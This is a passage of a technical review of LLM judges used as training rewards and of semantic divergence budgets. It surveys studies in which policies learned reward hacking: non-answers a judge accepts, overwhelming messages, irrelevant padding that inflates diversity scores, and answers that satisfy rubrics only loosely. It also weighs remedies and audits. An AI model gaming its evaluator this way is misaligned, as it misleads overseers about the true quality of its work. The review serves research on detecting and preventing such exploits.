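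Still, the policy in the earlier work by Huang and colleagues learned its exploit without any planted examples. The number of responses sampled may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues used 8,192 responses per training step, or about 3.7 million by step 450, while an entire run by Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800. A behavior that appears once in 10,000 responses would occur about eight times in the smaller run and about 370 times in the larger one. The two policies also differed in size and initial training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

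Results for newer judges were mixed. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted one of the 14 patterns on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4%, and never accepted the others. Lyu and colleagues did not train a policy against it because its exposure was so low. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the same year, accepted one pattern on 85% of problems but almost none of the rest, so an average over all 14 patterns would make it look much safer than it is. A judge that rejects every pattern on a known list can still have other weaknesses, which a larger policy might find.

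### Judges of messages and long answers

Many judges have to compare longer texts, whose meaning is harder to determine than that of a number. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks in simulated phone apps. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a list of correct ones. A program checks details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent answered, and an LLM judge decides whether free text, such as the reply itself, is equivalent to the expected text. On 450 labelled attempts, this verifier had a precision of 99%, compared with 53% for an LLM judge that assessed whole attempts without the exact checks.

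When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a reward, the agent learned to exploit the LLM judge in search tasks. The agent's final message is the only action to check in these tasks, so the outcome depended heavily on one comparison of free text. The agent's messages grew more complicated until they overwhelmed the judge and it accepted wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the text prevented this in later runs. The episode shows that the problem extends beyond mathematics, but Froger and colleagues give no error rates that would show how common it is.

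Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) directly compare a weak judge with a strong one in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets. This is close to an entailment judgment, since the judge must decide whether a long answer contains the meaning of a short statement.

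The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked their verdicts but supplied no rewards. On answers the policy gave before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues then calculated the weighted share of criteria newly accepted by the judge since the previous checkpoint that all three panel models rejected.

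| Judge that supplied the reward | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The strong judge still made errors, but the share of errors among its new verdicts did not grow during training. With the weak judge, a growing share of the apparent progress was false, and policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise on medical questions. Each condition had only one run, and the panel can make errors too, but an external health benchmark supports the result. With the weak judge, the policy's score on this benchmark peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while with the strong judge it was still improving at the end of training.

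The mix of errors hardly changed during training. GPT-5.4 sorted 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria by cause. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer had left it out or only implied it. In most of the remaining cases, the answer was on topic but did not make the required claim. About 8% of all cases were close to false merges, because the judge accepted a related but different concept as equivalent. The shares were similar for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. The policies had mostly learned to trigger ordinary mistakes more often, whereas those in the mathematics experiments had switched to outputs unlike any normal answer.

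The weak judge's reward didn't show when to stop training because it kept rising almost to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal in the policy's probabilities. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This difference estimates a KL divergence, and it shrinks as the policy learns to answer as the rubric requires. It followed the panel's verdicts closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

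Even an accurate judge did not guarantee better answers. On medical questions, the panel preferred answers from the model trained with the strong judge 86% of the time when it used the rubrics. When it judged overall quality without them, it preferred the answers from before training 78% of the time. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, so few criteria penalized false or unnecessary additions.

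### Rewards for giving different answers

A reward can also depend on how an answer compares with the policy's other answers to the same prompt. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce DARLING, a method that rewards answers for being both good and different. The policy writes eight answers, and a classifier decides which are equivalent. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. DARLING scales this score to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by a quality score.

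This reward favours false splits. Suppose five of eight equally good answers mean the same thing, and the other three each have a unique meaning. Each of the five differs from three of the other seven, so its diversity score is 3/7, or 0.43. Each of the other three scores 1. If the classifier wrongly separates one of the five from the rest, its score rises from 0.43 to 1, which more than doubles its reward. A policy could therefore get more reward by producing rewordings that the classifier mistakes for new ideas. A false merge would lower the reward, so training gives the policy no incentive to produce one.

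DARLING nevertheless worked well. In ten attempts, Llama 3.1 8B gave 5.28 distinct answers before training, 2.08 after ordinary training for quality, and 5.49 after training with DARLING. The DARLING model also scored higher on tests of quality. But the classifier that counted distinct answers was trained on the same human labels as the classifier that supplied the reward. If both mistake the same equivalent answers for distinct ones, the measured diversity is too high.

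The mathematics results are stronger evidence because a program checked the answers. Li and colleagues measured the share of problems a model solved at least once in 128 attempts. DARLING raised this share over ordinary training by 7.6 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 10.2 points for one with 14 billion. It also raised the accuracy of single attempts. A model that only reworded the same solutions would be unlikely to solve so many more problems.

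One of the paper's examples shows how uncertain the boundary is. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says that no explanation is needed. Before training, the model names Amazon four times. After training with DARLING, it names three different brands in four answers, one of them twice, and gives detailed reasons each time. Li and colleagues consider the two answers that name the same brand meaningfully different because the reasons differ, but for this user they are the same recommendation. By adding reasons, the model also ignores part of the request and gives its answers more ways to differ.

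A cruder measure of difference was easier to exploit. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the classifier with the share of four-word sequences in an answer that appeared in none of the others. This measure counts nearly any rewording as a difference, so it makes far more false splits. On mathematics problems, the policy often raised its score by switching to another language or commenting on the problem's difficulty. Its average accuracy on single attempts was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for training without any diversity reward and 26.9% for DARLING.

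Embeddings can have the same weakness. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) calculates the diversity of a group of answers from their embedding vectors. The score is a determinant, which for two vectors of length 1 equals 1 minus the square of their cosine. It is 0 for identical vectors, 0.19 for a cosine of 0.9, and 1 for vectors at right angles. For larger groups, the score is high only if the vectors point in many different directions.

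When the reward for quality depended only on whether the final answer was correct, the policy learned to solve the problem first and then add random or irrelevant text. The extra text didn't affect this reward, but it made the answers' embeddings less alike. Two identical solutions could then count as different, which has the same effect as a false split. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using a reward model that rates the whole response. With this change, their method raised the share of school mathematics problems solved at least once in ten attempts from 87.9% to 91.2%, while accuracy on single attempts stayed almost the same.

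The formula that turns similarities into a reward also matters. Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend a city to visit. When they rewarded the average distance between answers, two cities dominated the recommendations, because two groups of answers that are far apart already give a high average. The policy scored well without producing the diversity the designers intended, and this did not require the measure to misjudge any pair of answers. Rewarding the determinant instead produced a much wider range of cities.

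### Rewards for giving the same answer

A reward for agreement would favour the opposite error, false merges. Suppose each answer's reward is the share of the policy's other answers that the judge puts in the same meaning class. Every false merge then raises the reward by making different answers appear to agree. Even if the judge makes no errors, the policy can get the maximum reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong.

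The equivalence rule would affect which answers such a reward favours. Under the loose rule described earlier, "in the 1990s" matches both "1996" and "1998", so a policy that is unsure of the year could get more reward by giving the vague answer. Strict bidirectional entailment would treat all three as different, so the policy would gain nothing from the vague answer unless it gave that answer every time.

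Li and colleagues mention another method that uses semantic entropy in training, SEED-GRPO, which gives less weight to uncertain solutions in mathematics. It doesn't directly reward agreement, but if a judge's verdicts determine which solutions count as uncertain, a false merge would give some solutions too much weight.

### From rewards to a semantic divergence budget

None of these experiments limited how far a policy could shift probability between meaning classes. In all of them, the judge's verdict or a similarity score was part of the reward, so errors in the policy's favour directly raised its reward. If the judge only sorts outputs into meaning classes for a semantic divergence budget, fewer of its errors help the policy, because a false merge helps only when it puts an ordinary output in the same class as one with a higher reward.

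The definition of exposure would also have to include how often the judge puts a pattern in the same class as common, harmless outputs and how much extra reward the pattern earns, instead of how often the judge accepts the pattern. A policy would probably still find errors sooner if it already produced the relevant outputs fairly often, but the experiments by Lyu and colleagues do not test this.

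Huang et al. and Lyu et al. also trained without a KL penalty, so their results do not show what a token-level limit would have prevented. A rough calculation suggests such a limit could have helped. The policy used by Lyu et al. naturally produced a non-answer in about one of every 9,200 responses. Producing one every time would require a token-level divergence of at least ln 9,200, or 9.1 nats. A limit of 1 nat would keep non-answers below about 16% of responses.

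A semantic limit could be far weaker if the same judge also supplied the reward. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of the base model's responses to a hard problem, as some of these judges did, and puts every accepted response in one class. Moving all probability into that class produces a semantic divergence of ln 5, or 1.6 nats, whether the policy learns to solve the problem or to produce a non-answer that the judge accepts. A limit loose enough to permit the improvement would therefore also permit the exploit.

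Using a different judge to sort outputs into classes would probably solve this particular problem, since non-answers look nothing like solutions. Outputs that differ from ordinary ones in a single important detail would be a harder test. The rubric experiments come closest to this test, because the policy made the judge's ordinary errors more frequent, including some in which the judge confused related concepts. But that judge supplied the reward and did not sort outputs into classes. The penalty that Mu and colleagues apply to their agents' actions uses classes, but those classes contain no false merges for a policy to exploit.

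## Ways to harden the judge and the budget, and what an audit can guarantee

An optimizer gains from a false merge only if the budget doesn't count probability moved within the merged class. A developer can therefore try to reduce the judge's false merges or make the budget count movement within classes. Most remedies of either kind cause more false splits, and the developer still needs an audit to learn how many errors remain.

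### Exact checks before a model

A program can compare numbers, run code or list the files that an action leaves behind, leaving a model to judge only the rest. The result depends on how a developer combines the two. In the hybrid verifier that Huang and colleagues used for training, an answer passes if either the rules or the model accepts it, which raised recall by about three points. But when the rules wrongly accept an answer, the model can't overturn that, and it also wrongly accepts some answers itself. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a similar design that raised benchmark scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Nobody has reported how often the model in that design accepts wrong answers.

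For a semantic divergence budget, the opposite arrangement is safer. Two texts share a class only if both the program and the model accept the match, so two texts with different doses stay apart even if the model accepts them. Froger and colleagues' agent verifier works this way. This arrangement produces more false splits where the program is too literal. *Hybrid Reinforcement*, which describes a 2025 design that combines rules with model scores, gives an example in which the right answer was a list of ten numbers. A model wrote the list in two boxes instead of one, and two of three rule-based checkers rejected it.

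Exact checks can also make false merges. Gupta and Joshi report that one mathematics checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. Tests for code miss errors too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on programming tasks with about three tests each and compared them with models trained on about 105 other tests per task. The short test suites inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs from one model family that had passed the short suite and failed the long one. About 48% were wrong, and much of the rest failed because of faults in the long suite. Still, a checking program's errors are repeatable, and a developer can find the faulty line and fix it.

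### Agreement between different judges

Another remedy merges two texts only if several judges agree that they are equivalent. If two judges each wrongly merge 5% of different pairs, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25%. If their errors have a correlation ρ, the shared error rate is

0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for judges that pick the better of two answers. It averaged 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. At that value, two judges would share errors on 2.9% of pairs, nearly twelve times the independent rate. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07, which would reduce shared errors to 0.6% of pairs. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so requiring their agreement would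 split many equivalent texts.

The same weakness appears when models judge entailment. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 of the ChaosNLI items described earlier. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. On the 319 items where all nine agreed, their label matched the majority label from 100 people 90.9% of the time. If the judges had been equally accurate but independent, their unanimous labels would have been right almost every time. Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence of a correct label than it appears, although not every mismatch is a clear error, because people also disagree on some of these items.

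Agreement is better evidence that an answer is correct when the matching answers come from different models or prompts. In *Anchor and Check*, a second sample from the same model repeated a wrong answer 41% to 77% of the time, depending on the task, while a model from another family repeated it 19% to 44% of the time. The paper's strictest rule accepts an answer only if the same model gives it under a second prompt and another model also gives it. The rule accepted 70% of answers, and 5.4% of those were wrong, compared with 23.6% of all answers. The other 30% needed review. An equivalence judge could use a similar rule and keep unresolved pairs in separate classes.

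### A criterion that names consequences

A judge asked whether two texts "mean the same" has to guess which differences matter. In the archive example, where one output copies the records before deleting them and the other deletes them first, a better question is whether the same records would exist afterwards. *Anchor and Check* applies this idea by comparing only the field that later software will act on, such as the chosen option or the final number.

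But somebody has to list the consequences in advance, and an optimizer can still exploit whatever the list leaves out. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) trained a model to explain why access-control rules allow or block a request. A program could calculate exactly which features of the request caused each decision. One flawed verifier checked only that the cited features were enough to determine the decision and didn't penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to cite nearly everything. Its score from the verifier reached 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. An equivalence criterion therefore has to cover additions as well as omissions.

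### Training on minimal pairs

Minimal pairs can teach a judge what separates responses that meet a criterion from those that fail it. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, started with responses labelled as meeting or failing a criterion. One model rewrote each response to flip its label while changing as little else as possible. A second model checked each pair in both orders, and the researchers kept the pair only if both verdicts matched the intended labels. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge both to label single responses and to pick which response in a pair meets the criterion.

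Across six criteria, this raised the judge's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each label, from 87.9 to 90.4. The best frontier model tested without training examples, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 78.6 but beat the trained judge on one criterion, the use of tool parameters. Each criterion needed its own fine-tuned version of the judge. The second model's blind spots can pass into the training data. Nobody optimized the test responses against the judge.

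Gupta and Joshi describe a harder test, in which researchers fine-tuned a judge on non-answers that a search had found it would accept. Over ten training runs, the average number of wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42. A new search then found other non-answers that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. This kind of training reduces known weaknesses, but the developer has to keep looking for new ones.

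### A held-out judge

A stronger judge that isn't used in training can show when the training judge is failing. Huang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both used such a judge to find that rewards had stopped tracking quality. For a semantic budget, a developer could group the same outputs with each judge and calculate the divergence for each grouping. If the divergence stays flat under the training judge but grows under the stronger one, the policy is probably moving between texts that only the training judge treats as equivalent.

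The stronger judge can miss the same errors, so a small gap between the two doesn't prove safety. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge used for evaluation. A developer who repeatedly picks the checkpoint that the held-out judge scores highest starts to optimize against that judge as well.

Occasional correction may come too late. In another experiment in the survey, a flawed verifier caused the policy to collapse. Using a perfect verifier instead at every tenth step didn't prevent the collapse. Using it at every second step did, but the policy still produced the pattern that the flawed verifier rewarded.

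### Charging for movement inside classes

A budget can also count part of the divergence inside classes. Using the chain rule from the earlier section on budgets, let

D = semantic divergence + α × average divergence within classes

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 gives a semantic budget, and a weight of 1 gives a token-level budget. Because α is at most 1, D is never smaller than α times the token-level divergence. A limit of ε on D therefore keeps the token-level divergence below ε/α. With ε = 0.1 nats and α = 0.1, that is 1 nat, so any positive weight restores some limit on every output.

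In the archive example, moving all of the class's probability onto y2, the output that loses the records, produces 1.96 nats of divergence within classes. At a weight of 0.1, this counts as 0.196 nats, which exceeds a budget of 0.1 nats. The table gives the highest probability that y2 can reach within that budget. The last column gives the amount counted against the budget for the harmless style change described earlier, beginning every reply with "Sure".

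| Weight α | y2 starts at 1 in 100 | y2 starts at 1 in a million | Cost of always beginning with "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (semantic) | 72% | 72% | 0 nats |
| 0.01 | 69% | 60% | 0.046 nats |
| 0.1 | 34% | 9% | 0.46 nats |
| 1 (token-level) | 8% | 1.2% | 4.6 nats |

A weight of 0.01 leaves room for the change of style but hardly restrains y2. A weight of 0.1 restrains y2 much more, especially if it starts out very rare, but also prevents the change of style. No weight solves this. The penalty inside a class depends only on probabilities, so a harmless wording and a harmful one that were equally rare in the base model receive the same penalty.

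A harmful change can even incur a smaller KL penalty than a harmless one. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyzes training that rewards a model when its final answer matches the majority of its own answers. When the KL penalty is summed over tokens, the model can get this reward with the smallest penalty by changing only the few tokens of the final answer and keeping the long reasoning before it. Swapping two steps in a long procedure also changes few tokens, while a new style can affect every sentence.

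The mixed penalty is most useful as a safeguard against outputs that the base model almost never produced. Its weight is still a compromise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes of divergence penalties in general that a strong one holds back the policy if the reference model is poor, while a weak one lets the policy exploit errors in the reward.

### Capping the rise of single outputs

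A stricter limit caps how much more likely any single output can become. If P(y) ≤ k Q(y) for every output y, then summing over any set of flawed outputs shows that their total probability also rises by at most a factor of k. This holds even if nobody has identified the flawed outputs, and it doesn't depend on the judge's classes. With k = 2, the probability of y2 could rise from 1% to at most 2%.

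The best-known method with such a cap is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top share. If that share is 10%, no action's probability can rise more than tenfold. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that the expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of sampling from the base distribution. It adds that everything depends on the choice of base distribution and that the method does poorly in repeated games.

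According to *when to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the bound is useful if the failures that a teacher overlooks when writing a reward function are rare in the base distribution. The teacher shouldn't overlook mistakes that they often make, so the overlooked failures should have a very small probability, which is still small when multiplied by k.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) caps the action probabilities of a policy that has already been optimized. It limits each action's probability to β times its probability under a policy known to be safe enough, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Calibration data determine β. Rescaling can push probabilities back above the cap, so the true multiplier is β divided by the total probability left after capping.

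A cap on ratios suits short answers and choices among a few actions, but even there it can rule out much of the improvement a developer wants. If the base model solves a problem 20% of the time, k = 2 allows at most 40%. The cap is far more restrictive for long texts. If a text has 200 tokens and training raises the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of the whole text rises by a factor of about 7 × 10^15, so a cap on whole texts would forbid even this modest gain in confidence.

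A cap also leaves the original errors in place. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that discard outputs failing a learned safety filter, then favour the highest-reward outputs among the rest. It separates the unsafe outputs that the filter lets through from the extra weight that optimization gives them. Limiting how far the policy concentrates on some of the accepted outputs reduces only the extra weight. Even a policy that doesn't concentrate at all is still unsafe at the rate set by the filter's errors.

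### Treating uncertain pairs as different

A judge with graded output could merge two texts only when its confidence that they are equivalent is very high. If its confidence is too low to merge y1 and y2, y2 gets its own class, and a budget of 0.1 nats limits y2 to 8% instead of 72%. But every doubtful paraphrase then adds to the measured drift, and a developer who raises the budget to allow for this loses part of the protection.

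This remedy works only if the judge is uncertain when it is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol gave scores of at least 90 to nearly all the long passages with one negated sentence, so a threshold of 90 would still merge them. Disagreement within a panel is another possible sign of uncertainty, but the nine models in Kohli's experiment were unanimous and wrong on about 3% of all items.

### What an audit proves

An audit checks a random sample of verdicts by hand to estimate the error rate. In *Anchor and Check*, 16 of 200 merges were clearly wrong, which gives an estimate of 8% with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13%. If an audit of 300 verdicts finds no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a judge with a 1% error rate would pass 300 random checks only 4.9% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error.

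These limits assume that the checks are independent and the auditor is right. Three hundred pairs from ten questions give much less information than 300 pairs from 300 questions. The limits also hold only for the distribution the sample came from. Suppose y2 has a base probability of one in a million. An audit of 300 base outputs will almost certainly miss it, and the conclusion that fewer than 1% of base outputs are harmful will be correct. Training under a semantic budget of zero can then raise the probability of y2 to 50%.

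With the cap k, the audit's result would also limit how often the trained model produces harmful outputs. If at most 1% of the base model's outputs are harmful and training raises no output's probability by more than a factor of k = 10, at most 10% of the trained model's outputs are harmful. The bound is weaker for pairs in which both texts come from the trained model. A pair's probability can rise by a factor of k², here 100, so a 1% limit on pairs from the base model guarantees nothing.

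A semantic budget doesn't give a value for k, because it allows any rearrangement of probability within a class. Even with a budget of zero, the probability of y2 could rise by a factor of 50 if it started at 1%, and by a factor of 500,000 if it started at one in a million. A token-level budget doesn't give a value for k either, because KL divergence limits an average over outputs, not the largest ratio. It does limit the probability of each harmful event, through the inequality in the earlier section on budgets.

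The same structure appears in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), which studies training on an approximate reward. It proves that the loss from using it is at most a constant times the product of two quantities. The first is the variance of the reward's error on the distribution where the developer measured it. The second is the largest ratio of an output's probability under the optimized policies to its probability under that distribution. An audit can estimate the variance, but a small variance doesn't guarantee a small loss if the ratio can be huge.

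### Auditing before training

A developer can look for the errors that training is likely to find instead of sampling at random. The exposure audit by Lyu and colleagues does this. For each pool of problems, it used 4,000 samples from the starting policy, only about 5% of the responses in one training run. It also tested each pattern on 471 problems. But the audit can rank only patterns that somebody has already listed.

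Zhang's audit of programming tests found flaws without such a list. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the base model and counted those that passed the short test suite but failed the long one. These counts predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs during training (rank correlation 0.80), but they were of little use for predicting how much harm the flaws would do. After 400 steps, the models trained on the short suites scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new tasks, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs hadn't grown.

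Arunkumar and colleagues tested their verifiers on texts of known quality and measured how often each one preferred the worse text. The verifier that the model later exploited preferred the worse text 21% of the time and tended to score texts too high. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted what kind of failure training would produce. The size of the damage varied too much between repeated experiments to predict.

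To combine these ideas in an audit of a semantic budget, a developer could sample many outputs from the base model, group them with the judge, and compare the highest-reward member of each class with a common one. The optimizer's best response would use these same pairs, so the audit should find dangerous merges faster than a random audit would. Its error count wouldn't give an overall error rate, because the pairs aren't chosen at random. It would also miss any output too rare to appear in the sample.

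### Repeated audits during training

Because training changes the outputs, a developer can repeat a random audit on the current policy at each checkpoint. This avoids the need for k, at least up to that checkpoint. If ten separate audits each have a 5% chance of giving a limit that is too low, the chance that at least one does can reach 40%. Allowing each audit only a 0.5% chance keeps the overall chance below 5%. Each checkpoint then needs about 530 checks without an error to show an error rate below 1%, or 5,300 checks across all ten.

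Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover the next stretch of training. In some of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the policy began to exploit a second pattern only 10 or 20 steps after the first, so a developer who audits every 100 steps could miss the start of both.

### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't replace audits with better monitoring of the training run. Their proof compares two worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the responses, rewards and updates have the same distribution. Any monitor that uses only this record therefore raises an alarm equally often in both. A penalty for leaving the base distribution relies on the same information, so it can't guarantee fewer errors without also reducing correct responses.

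The argument also applies to meaning classes. If the reward and the judge's verdicts stay the same, the measured divergence is the same whether a merge is right or wrong. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the judge, such as a human label or the result of running a program.

Moya and colleagues then use audits to correct the policy. An auditor labels some of the accepted responses, and each update includes an extra step that lowers the probability of the errors the auditor finds. They remove the part of this step that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier accepts every correct response, lowering accepted errors at a fixed acceptance rate must raise correct responses by the same amount.

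They tested this on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the auditor labelled every accepted response, and 95.2% when it labelled a random quarter of them.

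Partial auditing had a large effect, but the task suited it because all the errors were of one kind, so correcting the audited ones also reduced the others. The formal guarantee assumes that the audits cover every error the policy produces and that the labels are correct. Rare errors of many different kinds would need many more audits. In a semantic budget, the equivalent correction would be to split a class whenever an audit finds a wrong merge and recalculate the divergence. The correction would also have to generalize to unaudited merges.

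### Would stronger judges make the problem small?

One could reasonably object that judges keep improving, so their remaining errors may soon be too rare to matter. Some evidence supports this. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger of their two judges, the share of errors among newly accepted criteria didn't grow. Arunkumar and colleagues found that an LLM judge did no harm, although it only had to identify which features an explanation cited. Zhang's result suggests that even a persistently flawed reward can do little damage over a short run.

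A judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to its safety. In experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited the more accurate of two related verifiers more often. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark but averaged only 71% on a safety benchmark. A judge also has to stay accurate as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

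Under a semantic budget, if a better judge makes a tenth as many false merges but still merges y1 and y2, the highest probability that y2 can reach doesn't change. With a budget of 0.1 nats, it is still 72%. The better judge helps only if it separates that pair, or if its remaining errors are so rare that the policy never samples them. The second condition may well hold for small policies and short runs, but it becomes less likely as training runs sample more responses.

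The reply is therefore most convincing for judges that compare short answers with a reference or check one well-defined criterion, since several such judges have held up under training. It is weaker for long free text, where current judges still give high similarity scores to passages that contradict each other in one sentence. There, a developer relying on a semantic budget would still need a token-level backstop and repeated audits, even with the best judge available.
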